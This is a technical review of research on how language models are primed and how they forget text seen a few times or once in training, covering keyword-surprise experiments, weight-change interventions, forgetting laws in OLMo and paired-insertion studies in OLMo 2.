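The experiment does not show what a single exposure does. Sun and colleagues report the link between surprise and priming after as few as three exposures. In that test, the text appeared once every 20 batches, with ordinary Alpaca batches in between. By the third appearance, more surprising texts clearly caused more priming, though three exposures did not necessarily cause as much priming as 20.

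The researchers also varied how often the model saw the text, from every batch to once in 50 batches, and the link survived at every spacing. But they measured priming when training on the text had finished, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last through thousands of further steps. The next section describes an experiment on forgetting over longer training.

The other main limit is that the priming score covers only the keyword itself. If training on "vermilion" also made "scarlet" or "crimson" more or less likely, the score would not show it. Sun and colleagues suggest extending the measure to synonyms, broader terms and related words.

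### Rewriting the text to make the keyword less surprising

Surprising keywords tend to appear in strange texts, so some other feature of those texts might explain the correlation between surprising keywords and priming. Sun and colleagues therefore tried to raise the keyword's probability while keeping the content the same.

They called the method "stepping-stone" rewriting. Gemini lengthened the text so that it explained the idea and used a closely related word before reaching the keyword. One original text read "the primary color of a ripe banana is vermilion". In the rewritten version, the banana is a bright red-orange colour, "more accurately described as vermilion". A model that has just processed "red-orange" gives "vermilion" a much higher probability.

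The researchers rewrote the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 texts in all. An appendix lists the experiment among those that used only four keywords, so there may have been fewer. This rewriting cut the median priming score by 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and by about 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama. The models still memorized the original texts.

Some of this fall could come from how the researchers chose the texts. The texts that scored highest in one set of runs probably include some that did so by luck, and those would tend to score lower in a second set even without rewriting. The researchers also tried two other kinds of rewriting in PaLM 2. In one, Gemini rephrased the text in the same style, and the researchers then shuffled the sentences. In the other, Gemini described what would follow if the text were true. Both reduced priming by less than the stepping-stone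 method did, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

But stepping-stone rewriting changes more than the keyword's probability. It also lengthens the text, adds a related word, and changes the words just before the keyword. The last change may matter a great deal because, according to the equations in the previous section, the effect on another prompt depends on how similar its hidden state is to the one in the training context. In the original banana text, the keyword follows "the primary color of a ripe banana is", which closely resembles a test prompt such as "The color of polluted water is", whereas the rewritten text replaces that phrase with "more accurately described as", which does not. The rewriting could therefore reduce priming by making the contexts less alike, even if surprise played no part.

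Sun and colleagues describe the method as dividing the surprise between the keyword and the words that lead up to it. In the rewritten banana text, the surprising word is probably now the related word, "red", because the model gives "yellow" a higher probability. Training might then make "red" or "orange" more likely on other colour prompts, which the priming score would not measure. So some of the priming may have moved to another word instead of disappearing.

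A cleaner test would leave the sentence with the keyword unchanged and alter only the text before it. For example, an earlier sentence could mention that the bananas on some island are red-orange. The test would also measure "red" and "orange" on the colour prompts. The rewriting experiment supports a causal role for surprise but does not isolate its effect.

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) describes a different kind of experiment that supports the same conclusion. The researchers left the wording of the training texts unchanged and excluded the most surprising tokens from the loss. Their usual cut-off excluded tokens to which the model gave a probability below about 0.4, which were 20 to 24 per cent of the total. The models then lost almost none of their ability on other tasks. Excluding the most surprising quarter of tokens worked better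 than excluding a random quarter or the least surprising quarter, so the benefit did not come simply from training on fewer tokens.

That study measured performance on other tasks, which can suffer for many reasons besides one word becoming too common. Its cut-off was 400 times the threshold in the Outlandish results. The study supports the idea that surprising tokens cause more side effects, but not the figure of 0.001.

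### Discarding the largest weight changes

The researchers' second method left the text alone and altered the result of training. After 20 batches, they compared every weight with its value before the first batch. They reset the weights with the largest 8 per cent of changes to their old values and kept all the other changes. In symbols, the final weights were

w_final = w_before + m × (w_after − w_before)

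where m is 0 for the largest changes and 1 for the rest.

Sun and colleagues arrived at this method by accident. Other researchers had found that a model could keep its performance on a new task with only the largest 10 per cent of the weight changes. Sun and colleagues first tried keeping only the largest 15 per cent in PaLM 2, but both memorization and priming persisted. When they instead kept only the next 15 per cent, priming fell. This led them to discard the largest changes and keep the rest. Discarding 4 per cent reduced priming only mildly, so they settled on 8 per cent.

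The table shows the fall in the priming score under both interventions.

| Model | Stepping-stone rewriting | Discarding the largest 8% of changes |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 96% |
| Gemma | about 50% | about 70% |
| Llama | about 50% | about 50% |

Memorization remained largely intact in all three models, and in PaLM 2 the procedure did not harm the prediction of ordinary Wikipedia text. Unlike the rewriting, this experiment did not alter the keyword's probability before training, so it provides little evidence about whether surprise causes priming. It does suggest that a model can learn a text largely without the word spreading to other prompts.

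The contrast between the two scores may make memorization and priming look more separate than they are. Suppose the keyword's probability after training is 0.99 in its own text and 0.01 on another prompt, and the procedure lowers its logit by 3.2 in both places. The probability falls to 0.80 in the text and to 0.0004 on the other prompt, a drop of 96 per cent in the second case. If the word started at 0.00001 in the text, the memorization score falls from 99,000 to about 80,000, which would hardly show on a logarithmic plot. The largest weight changes could therefore make the keyword more likely everywhere, including in the training text. Comparing logits would show whether this happened.

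The size of a weight change also seems to be a poor guide to its side effects, although the evidence concerns forgetting and not priming. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented facts and then counted how many real facts the models had begun to get wrong. Adding a penalty for moving the weights too far left these losses near 10 percentage points, about the same as in ordinary training. A stronger penalty reduced the losses only by making the models worse at learning the new facts. A penalty for changing the models' output probabilities worked much better.

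### Why surprise predicts priming

Sun and colleagues write that "the mechanism still eludes us", but they considered one natural explanation. To memorize a text, a model has to raise the keyword's probability to nearly 1. This takes a rise of 2.3 nats in log probability if the keyword starts at 0.1, and 11.5 nats if it starts at 0.00001. If part of every rise spills over to other prompts, words that were more surprising to begin with should spill over more.

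The researchers tested this by tracking memorization and priming scores over the first five training steps. In PaLM 2, texts with larger gains in memorization also had larger gains in priming. This link did not appear in Llama or Gemma, even though keyword probability predicted priming in those models too. The fine-tuned version of PaLM 2 also differed significantly from the original, despite having the same architecture. A model's earlier training must therefore affect how closely the two scores move together.

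However, five steps may be too few to reject the explanation, because surprising words gain their advantage mainly over repeated steps, as the previous section showed. Even a keyword that starts with a probability of 0.1 gets 90 per cent of the first push that an almost impossible one gets, according to the formula in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026).

If each step raises the logit by half the remaining error, as in the simple calculation from the previous section, then after 20 exposures a keyword that started at a probability of 0.1 in its text would become about 8 times as likely on a prompt with half the similarity. The increase would be about 21 times for a keyword that started at 0.01, 50 times for 0.001 and 140 times for 0.00001. Repetition can therefore produce the general trend that Sun and colleagues found. But the effect shrinks gradually as the starting probability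 rises past 0.001, so repetition does not explain why priming nearly disappears above that level.

Low probability may matter only when the model gives a different word a high probability. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes much of the damage from fine-tuning to such cases, called "confident conflicts", in which the correct token has a low probability and another token has a high one. "The color of a ripe banana is vermilion" is probably a confident conflict, because the model gives "yellow" a high probability. "Tajikistan" after "the artist was from" is different, since many countries would fit. In the Outlandish results, entropy alone predicted priming less well than keyword probability did. Comparing texts with equally unlikely keywords but different entropies would show whether the combination of low probability and low entropy matters.

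Similarity between contexts is another candidate. The best evidence for it comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who taught models to match invented places with real countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers made of letters and digits. The models learned both sets completely. With a million invented facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real facts by 39 percentage points. The random identifiers never reduced it by more than 4 points.

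They then created two intermediate sets by replacing parts of the realistic names with random characters. Before training, they measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states for each set and those for real cities, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average ranged from 0.45 for the random identifiers to 0.71 for the realistic names. After training on 10,000 facts from each set, accuracy fell more for the sets with higher similarity, from 2.1 percentage points for the random identifiers to 10.3 for the realistic names.

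Kaplan and colleagues explain this with an equation of the same form as the last-layer update in the previous section. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the model more likely to answer "Greece" when someone asks about Milan, because the model represents the two names similarly. Learning the same thing about a random identifier produces an equally strong update but hardly affects the model's answers about Milan.

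The same reasoning explains why training on "vermilion" affects colour prompts more than job prompts, but it does not by itself explain the role of surprise. The texts with surprising keywords may also happen to resemble the test prompts more. The Outlandish examples hint at this. Two of the 11 kinds of text end with an odd general statement, such as the one about the ripe banana, that has almost the same form as a test prompt. The true texts among the published examples end quite differently, for instance with what it takes "to become a teacher". Researchers could check this without further training by comparing the hidden states at the end of each text with those for the test prompts. If surprise no longer predicted priming among texts whose endings were equally similar to the test prompts, similarity would be the better explanation.

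It is also unclear whether shared meaning or shared wording makes contexts similar. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated the two. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a main subject of study, and taught a model about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on reasoning questions, either about people it already knew or about the remaining people, whom it did not know. They tested the copies on known people left out of the fine-tuning.

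Fine-tuning on unknown people made the model less accurate, and the drop depended mainly on how similar a question's wording was to that of the training questions. Accuracy fell by 25.6 per cent on questions of the same form as the training questions. On questions with similar wording, it fell by 18.8 per cent if the meaning was the same and by 16.6 per cent if it was different. On questions with different wording, it fell by only 6.7 per cent if the meaning was the same and by 5.9 per cent if it was different. Matelsky and colleagues likewise found that the effects of training on one sentence depended more on shared words than on shared meaning.

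The Outlandish tests cannot separate the effect of the theme from the effect of the word "color". "The color of polluted water is" has the same theme as a text about vermilion, but it also contains "color", which comes just before "vermilion" in the hurricane text. Prompts about jobs have neither the theme nor the word. An opening such as "She painted the fence" would help separate the effects, because it invites a colour without using the word "color". If "vermilion" also became much more likely after that opening, the theme itself would matter.

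Dang and colleagues also found that the damage was partly reversible. When they trained the model on unknown people and finished with questions about known people, which made up 20 per cent of the training data, its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known people. Putting those questions last worked better than mixing them in at random. They measured wrong answers rather than the probability of a single word, but their result suggests that a side effect measured straight after fine-tuning may shrink once training returns to familiar text.

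## Invented facts inserted into OLMo's pretraining

The vermilion experiment measured the keyword's probability right after training on the text. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) tracks how such a gain changes as training continues. The researchers inserted passages about invented subjects into the pretraining of OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo 2, and checked the model's predictions after every training step. The passages state facts, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a neutral word, but it compares one exposure with ten and tests rewordings as well as the original text.

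### Passages, schedules and probes

GPT-4 wrote 120 passages in the style of an encyclopedia. One describes the fortieth government of Mars, led by a prime minister called Zorgon. Because the subjects were fictional, OLMo could not have learned about them earlier.

The researchers took saved copies of OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from points at which the models had processed about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They restored the optimizer's state and continued the original training run with the same text in the same order, except for the passages they inserted. Each batch held about 4.2 million tokens. Chang and colleagues assigned 40 passages to each of three schedules:

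- once, at the first step
- ten times word for word, every 100 steps from step 0 to step 900
- ten times at the same steps, in a different paraphrase each time

After 1,000 steps, they trained the model for another 1,500 steps on ordinary text alone.

Each passage came with 15 probes, sentences whose last few words the model had to predict. The researchers recorded the log-probability the model assigned to those words. The 1,800 probes were of three kinds, with 600 of each.

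| Kind of probe | Sentence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Copied from the passage | Mars "underwent significant political reform under" → Zorgon's leadership |
| Semantic generalization | Reworded, with the same ending | Mars "experienced substantial political transformation during" → Zorgon's leadership |
| Compositional generalization | New, combining facts from several sentences | A drive for ties between worlds led to an agreement with one of Mars's moons → Deimos |

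A gain on the reworded sentences shows that the effect does not depend on the passage's exact wording. But the reworded sentence still mentions Mars and ends in "Zorgon's leadership". The model may have linked Zorgon with Mars, or it may have become more likely to name Zorgon after any sentence about political reform. A probe about reform in France would distinguish these possibilities, but the set doesn't include one. The experiment therefore tests only whether the effect spreads to other wordings of the same fact, which is narrower than the spread of "vermilion" to polluted water.

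The compositional probes are less like the training text, because the researchers told GPT-4 to avoid the passage's words as far as possible. These probes gained the least, which fits the evidence that effects spread mainly through shared words, although combining facts is also harder than repeating them.

### The gain from a single exposure

When the model trained on a passage once, the average log-probability of the endings rose immediately on all three kinds of probe, then declined as training continued on other text. The increase was largest for copied sentences and smaller for reworded ones.

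Because of momentum, the full gain took several steps to appear. Chang and colleagues therefore looked for the highest log-probability within 50 steps of the exposure, by which time only about 0.5 per cent of the passage's gradient remained in the running average. They defined effectivity as the rise from just before the exposure to this peak:

effectivity = ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the probe's ending. Average effectivity was highest for passages the model saw once, because the first exposure produced the largest gain. Passages shown ten times also gained most from the first exposure, and the later ones added roughly equal amounts. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller one. Models further along in pretraining gained no more than earlier ones, even at the same learning rate.

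These scores are probably somewhat too high. The highest of 50 noisy measurements will usually exceed the starting value, even for a passage the model never saw. The researchers trained the model on all 120 passages, which left none for comparison, so part of the first gain could come from the model learning the passages' shared style. However, the jump also appears in the averaged curves, which do not depend on picking a peak.

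Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found the same pattern when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from scratch. Its predictions of the text in a batch improved sharply just after it trained on that batch, but it later lost much of the improvement.

### Retainability and the forgetting law

To measure the decline, Chang and colleagues defined retainability as the fraction of the gain that remains *t* steps after the peak that follows the last exposure:

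R(t) = [ℓ(peak + t) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)]

"Before" means before the first exposure. If an ending's log-probability starts at −8 nats, peaks at −6 and later falls to −7.3, the model has kept 0.7 nats of a 2-nat gain, so retainability is 0.35. Retainability is zero when the model has lost the whole gain.

Plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps, average retainability fell in nearly a straight line:

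R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a log(t₂ / t₁)

The decay constant *a* sets the speed of the loss. The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, but it must be 10, because the projected point of complete loss is listed as about 11 in "log(Tokens)". In base 10 that is roughly 100 billion tokens, whereas with natural logarithms it would be about 60,000, less than 2 per cent of a single batch.

For the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, the decay constant for copied sentences after ten identical exposures was 0.25. The model therefore lost 25 percentage points of the gain with every tenfold increase in steps. The projected point of complete loss was 11.02, or about 25,000 steps, which gives

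R(t) ≈ 0.25 log₁₀(25,000 / t)

| Steps after the peak | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 | 85% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 10% (projected) |
| 25,000 | 0% (projected) |

If the ten exposures had made an ending 7.4 times as probable (a gain of 2 nats), then after 1,000 steps the ending would still be about twice as probable as it was at the start.

The constants and projections varied with the schedule and the kind of probe. These are the results for the same model:

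| Schedule | Probe | Decay constant | Projected steps to complete loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten identical exposures | Memorization | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| | Semantic | 0.25 | 23,000 |
| | Compositional | 0.20 | 50,000 |
| Ten paraphrases | Memorization | 0.21 | 56,000 |
| | Semantic | 0.23 | 21,000 |
| | Compositional | 0.15 | 180,000 |

Identical repeats produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the model lost those gains faster. By step 2,000, the remaining gains were similar.

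All the published constants come from the ten-exposure schedules. Chang and colleagues plot the decline after a single exposure but give no constant for it. The gain from a single exposure probably loses a larger share early on than the combined gain from ten. By the tenth exposure, the gain from the first was 900 steps old and past its steepest decline, so parts of the combined gain were already fading slowly. Applying the constant of 0.25 to a sentence the model saw once would therefore probably overstate how much of the gain remains.

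### The learnability threshold

If a gain disappears completely after some number of training steps, a model that sees the fact less often than that has to start again each time. When the fact returns before the previous gain has gone, the gains accumulate, and the model may eventually produce the fact in its answers. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval that allows this the learnability threshold. They suggest that this is why language models are poor at recalling facts that few documents mention. They note that the real threshold probably differs from their projections and depends partly on how many related facts the training text contains.

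The forgetting law implies a gradual change at the threshold. Suppose every exposure adds the same gain and each gain fades separately according to the formula above, although the formula's constant was measured on combined gains. After a long period of regular exposures, the total gain remaining just before the next exposure would be as follows.

| Steps between exposures | Total remaining, as a multiple of one exposure's gain |
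|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 |
| 2,500 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 |
| 250 | 10.5 |

A fact that returns every 10,000 steps is well inside the threshold, yet the model keeps only about an eighth of one gain. The total gain also levels off, at a height that depends on how often the fact appears. A common word would behave the same way. "Mauve" appears in web text far more often than once in 100 billion tokens, so on this account its regular appearances would sustain most of its probability, and one extra sentence would add a temporary increase.

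The gain may never reach zero. The researchers measured about 1,500 steps and extrapolated the line to 25,000. They call the relationship a power law, but the formula they fitted is logarithmic. A true power law never reaches zero, so there would be no threshold. A power law that matched the formula at 10 and 1,000 steps would still leave about 19 per cent of the gain at 25,000 steps.

Bordt and Pawelczyk provide some evidence that a trace can last longer than Chang and colleagues projected. Early in their training run they inserted the answers to benchmark questions, some of them 144 times. The effect was still statistically significant after about 150 billion more tokens. Chang and colleagues projected that the original OLMo model of similar size would lose all effect of ten identical exposures at the middle checkpoint after around 40 billion tokens. But 144 exposures are far more than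 ten, and an odd result among the less repeated questions led Bordt and Pawelczyk to suspect that their groups of questions differed from the start.

Batch size also changes the threshold. With batches one sixteenth as large, the model gained more from each exposure on average, but the gain was projected to disappear after about 2.8 billion tokens instead of 105 billion. The difference is much smaller in steps, about 11,000 against 25,000. A gain that lasts through 10,000 steps of small-batch fine-tuning has therefore lasted through far less text than one that lasts through 10,000 steps of pretraining.

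Even a lasting gain can be too small to produce a correct answer. Bordt and Pawelczyk created thousands of paraphrases of four of the invented passages. Every 1,000 steps, they adjusted how many they included in the training text to keep the probability of the right answers rising. The paraphrases used 26 million tokens, about 0.012 per cent of the training data. At the end, the model answered 25 per cent of questions about the passages correctly.

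### Recall fades faster than recognition

An earlier study, Orhan (2023), *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, shows how much the apparent lifetime of a memory depends on the test. Orhan trained 19 models on sets of 600 recent sentences from blogs. In the recognition test, a model passed if it gave the sentence it had seen a lower loss than a similar one. After one exposure, nearly all the models passed with high accuracy, even when the two sentences differed by a single synonym. In the recall test, a model had to complete a sentence from its first half by greedy decoding. One exposure was far from enough for reliable recall, but most models could reliably recall ordinary sentences after three.

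Orhan tested retention only after three exposures, in a 6-billion-parameter model. Recall fell sharply within about ten updates on news text, then declined slowly. For ordinary sentences, it was still above chance after 100,000 updates. Recognition lasted much better. Chang and colleagues saw a more gradual decline partly because they measured log-probability, which reflects small changes. Under greedy decoding, a slight drop in a word's probability can make another word the most likely choice and spoil the rest of the sentence.

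The part of this study closest to co-occurrence used strings of 25 random words from *Moby-Dick*. After about ten updates on news text, the model could no longer complete these strings, but it could still distinguish them from new ones. Word sequences can therefore leave a trace in a model even when they state no fact. The test covered only the trained strings, so it does not show whether their words became more likely in other text.

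In 2026, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* reported a similar gap for facts. A model that could no longer answer questions about a statement correctly could still assign that statement a higher probability than it did originally.

### Strange facts last longer than ordinary ones

Before the vermilion experiment, Google DeepMind researchers had studied how long language models retain fabricated facts. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter PaLM model on five absurd claims, one at a time. One was that the ocean floor is a marketplace for symphony dreams. Each claim had four to six keywords and 200 different phrasings.

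After 200, 50 or even 10 presentations, the model's ability to predict the keywords fell quickly and then levelled off. It still predicted some of them correctly 10,000 steps later. The abstract gives a lifetime of "tens of thousands" of steps, but the runs the paper describes lasted 10,000 to 15,000. When the researchers presented a claim only once every 1,200 steps, the effect of each presentation lasted until the next.

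This looks far more durable than the gains in OLMo, but each batch held only two examples. The inserted text therefore made up half of a batch, and the 10,000 later steps covered about 20,000 examples, roughly as many as ten OLMo batches. The absurd claims also contained highly improbable words, and repeated training can greatly increase the probability of such words.

Surprise cannot be the whole explanation, because the model lost jumbled versions of the claims faster, even though their keywords were also hard to predict. It was also faster to lose ordinary texts that used the same keywords sensibly, such as one about a symphony orchestra playing in a theatre. A text that uses a neutral word ordinarily is more like these texts than like the absurd claims. The absurd claims' long lifetimes are therefore a poor guide to how long a model would stay more likely to produce "mauve" after training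 on a text about a mauve curtain.

The researchers suggest that the absurd claims lasted because the later fine-tuning hardly interfered with them. The weight changes from training on a claim were almost perpendicular to those from the main task, with a cosine similarity of 0.003, compared with 0.88 between two successive blocks of training on a claim. But weight changes from unrelated tasks are often nearly perpendicular in a network with billions of weights, so the low similarity alone does not explain why the ordinary versions faded sooner.

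### When one exposure ends in a net loss

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, used Chang and colleagues' invented passages but got a very different result. They inserted 60 passages once each while training OLMo on abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For models from the end of pretraining, this training lowered the average log-probability of the probes' endings.

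The researchers attribute the difficulty to a fall in what they call knowledge entropy. Each feed-forward layer, one of the main components of a transformer, adds up many stored vectors, giving each a weight that depends on the input. Kim and colleagues averaged the sizes of these weights over a sample of text, scaled them to add up to 1, and calculated their entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A layer that used four vectors equally would have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39, but this would fall to 0.17 if one vector had 97 per cent of the weight and the other three had 1 per cent each. The researchers added up the entropies of all the layers and found that the total fell throughout pretraining. Vectors with large weights receive large gradients, so a model that relies on fewer vectors may keep overwriting them. When the researchers increased the use of the less active vectors in the final model, it learned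 more and forgot less, which supports this explanation, although it still did worse than models from the middle of pretraining.

The learning rate probably also contributed to the final model's smaller improvement. Kim and colleagues trained at a rate of 0.0004, although OLMo's own rate had fallen to its lowest level by the end of pretraining. At 0.0004, the average log-probability across passages inserted once and passages inserted in ten paraphrases improved by 25.2 per cent in an early model and 18.8 per cent in the final one. At 0.0001, the figures were 21.6 and 22.6 per cent, so the final model was no longer at a disadvantage. Chang and colleagues found no such disadvantage, but they kept close to OLMo's original training and measured the peak gain, whereas Kim and colleagues measured the gain that remained after all the training.

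Whether a model retains a fact can also depend more on the text that follows than on how the model learned the fact. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more. The model still answered correctly about the first fact 8 to 9 per cent of the time when the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44 to 48 per cent when they came as varied examples. The format of the first fact made little difference.

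One exposure can also have a lasting effect even when the net result is a loss. Training on biomedical abstracts could make every sentence about Martian politics less likely, including those from passages the model had never seen. If the log-probability of an ending fell by 0.3 nats after one exposure but would have fallen by 0.5 without it, the exposure would still have left a gain of 0.2 nats. Kim and colleagues could not detect such a gain because they compared each model only with its own starting point. Banaei and colleagues used a separate comparison model in 2026.

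## Documents shown once to OLMo 2

In October 2026, Banaei and colleagues compared two nearly identical training runs, one of which included documents the other lacked. Their study is the closest test so far of what a model retains from text it processes once.

### Two runs that differ in 0.2 per cent of their text

The Allen Institute trained OLMo 2 1B on about 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for checking whether a model trained on a given text, describes this stage as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture while the learning rate falls. According to the developers' report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the mixture combines strictly filtered web pages with specialised material, much of it synthetic, and is meant partly to improve the model's mathematics.

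The institute released three runs of this stage that process the data in different random orders. A number called the seed fixes the order, so anyone can reconstruct it. Banaei and colleagues took one of these runs as their control and repeated it with substitutions:

1. They collected arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts, and searched all of OLMo 2's training data for copies. They dropped 156 candidates that shared a passage of at least 40 words with it.
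2. They grouped documents by source and length, sorted each group by how well the model predicted the text before mid-training, and paired neighbours.
3. For each pair, a coin flip decided which document to insert and which to hold out.
4. They rebuilt the control's data order and put the inserted documents in place of some of the original chunks, leaving every other chunk where it was.
5. They trained a new model from the same starting point and scored both documents of every pair under both models.

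There were 7,814 pairs. Most of the inserted documents appeared once, and some appeared up to 32 times. Together they took up 0.197 per cent of the chunks.

A document's gain is the difference between its average log-probability per token under the new model and under the control:

gain(d) = L_new(d) − L_control(d)

The effect of exposure is the inserted document's gain minus its partner's gain, averaged over all pairs. Suppose an inserted paper scores −2.40 under the new model and −2.45 under the control, a gain of 0.05. Its held-out partner scores −2.47 and −2.50, a gain of 0.03, so the estimated effect for this pair is 0.02 nats per token. Subtracting the control's score removes the influence of how predictable each document is, and subtracting the partner's gain removes changes that affect similar documents whether or not the model trained on them.

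The two runs also used different numbers of processors and slightly different software, which can cause small numerical deviations. Because the inserted documents were chosen by coin flip, there is no reason to expect these deviations to favour them.

### A gain that is clear only on average

The main analysis covers the 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. Just under half of these documents were arXiv papers, a third were Wikipedia pages and the rest were StackExchange posts. The average effect was 0.0221 nats per token (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0212 to 0.0229), and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4 per cent of pairs.

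A gain of this size would raise a token's probability from 10 per cent to about 10.2 per cent, which nobody would notice in the model's writing. Over a document of 1,000 tokens, the gains would add up to 22 nats, making the whole document about four billion times as probable. Even so, the model would have practically no chance of writing it out word for word.

The effect is also hard to see in any one document, because its standard deviation across pairs was 0.0309, larger than its average. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of held-out documents, the researchers could identify only 3.8 per cent of the inserted ones, or 8.8 per cent after adjusting for the noise in each document's score. Detection was much easier with sets of documents, and thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted document in each pair.

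An average over tokens doesn't show which tokens became more probable. Every token could have become 2 per cent more probable, or one token in 20 could have gained 0.44 nats (about 55 per cent) while the others stayed the same. The difference matters a great deal for a neutral word, because in the second case its probability could have risen by about 55 per cent or not at all.

*Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) gives a hint from a much smaller experiment. It trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch, using eight random seeds. For each seed, several copies were identical until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, one of the 256 rows in the batch contained a 194-token passage, either about Jimmie Nicol, a real person whose name appears four times in the training text, or about an invented person called Gizmo Harrington. Fifty steps later, the model trained on a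 passage predicted it better than the model trained on the other one, by 0.039 nats for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one. The difference had the same sign for all eight seeds. Counting only content words increased the effects by about a third, so a colour name may gain somewhat more than the average token, though probably not many times more.

This experiment also fills a gap in the OLMo 2 study, which added thousands of documents to the training text together. Speck and Shepard compared models whose training text differed in only one passage, so they could attribute the difference between the models to that passage.

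### Forgetting that the final model hides

Banaei and colleagues scored all their documents on 24 saved copies of each model, about 1,000 steps apart. The effect was almost zero before a model trained on a document, jumped at the first saved copy afterward, and then declined. Both models processed identical text after the document, so the decline shows that further training was erasing the effect.

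Averaged over all the documents, 68 per cent of the measured peak gain remained after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39 per cent after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19 per cent after 12,000 to 16,000. The gain faded quickly at first and then more slowly, as in the forgetting law that Chang and colleagues fitted. These shares are upper bounds because the first measurement came an average of 495 steps after the exposure, when some of the gain had probably already faded.

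The timing of the exposure changed both the height of the peak and the share that survived. The last column multiplies the two.

| Time of exposure | Measured peak (nats per token) | Share left at the end | Gain left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.018 |

Early documents gained four times as much as late ones but then lost most of it, so both groups ended with nearly the same gain. A researcher who had only the final model would see just these similar gains and might conclude that the model forgets nothing. The learning rate fell linearly to zero over the 23,852 steps, so the model saw early documents at a higher rate than late ones, but it also had more training left in which to forget them. In this run, the effects of the higher learning rate and the longer subsequent training nearly cancelled out.

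The learning rate was about 12 times as high at step 2,000 as at step 22,000, but the measured peak was only four times as high. Part of this difference may come from the delay of a few hundred steps before the first measurement, since gains made early in training would have faded more in that time.

Weight decay, which shrinks most weights slightly at every step, cannot explain most of the forgetting. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) uses a formula in which each step multiplies what remains of earlier updates by one minus the product of the learning rate and the decay setting. With OLMo 2's settings, this would remove only about 9 per cent of an early update over the whole stage. The early documents lost at least 79 per cent of their peak, so most of the forgetting must come from later text pushing the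 weights in other directions.

Bergsma and colleagues also found that a model sometimes predicts earlier training text better than recent text. They trained models on similar batches throughout and then measured the final model's loss on each batch. In one run, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its value after 70 per cent of training, and the final model had its lowest loss on batches from before the drop.

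When the learning rate stays constant, nothing offsets the effect of later training, and the forgetting is easy to see. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, trained a model with 100 million parameters this way. It predicted recently processed text better than new text, but much of that advantage disappeared between 1 billion and 5 billion tokens after it processed the text. The pattern was the same whether they tested the model after 20 billion tokens of training or 500 billion. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted text at different phases of pretraining and also found that models can forget material that does not appear again. The equal gains at the end of OLMo 2's mid-training therefore reflect its schedule, and provide little evidence about what the model retains from a sentence in the 4 trillion tokens before mid-training.

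Speck and Shepard could no longer detect any effect of their passages at the end of training, but a small effect could have remained. For the invented person, their test could reliably detect only differences of 0.025 nats or more. If the model had kept 21 per cent of the gain, as OLMo 2 did for its early documents, about 0.008 nats would have remained. The measured difference was 0.0095 nats, which is close to that figure but could just as well be noise.

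### Most of the average effect survives post-training

The learning rate reaches zero at the end of mid-training, so whatever remains of a document's gain stays in the model until someone trains it further. Banaei and colleagues trained both models further with the Allen Institute's post-training recipe, using the same data in the same order and the same seeds. The recipe consists of instruction tuning, direct preference optimization and two rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the answers and assigns the rewards.

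| After this stage | Average effect (nats per token) | Share of the original effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 100% |
| Instruction tuning | 0.0155 | 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.0199 | 90% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 89% |

The model in the last row is at the same point in training as the assistant the institute released. The rise after direct preference optimization is odd, since both models trained on the same data in that stage. The stage may have widened existing differences in probability.

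Low learning rates probably help explain why so much survived. The learning rate was at most 40 per cent of mid-training's starting rate during instruction tuning, about 3 per cent during direct preference optimization, and less than 1 per cent during reinforcement learning.

The average effect was stable, but some individual pairs lost their advantage while others gained one. The effects for individual pairs after mid-training correlated at only 0.59 with those after instruction tuning, and at 0.32 with those after reinforcement learning. If single words behave the same way, a model could keep 89 per cent of the average effect over many words and still lose its preference for any particular one.

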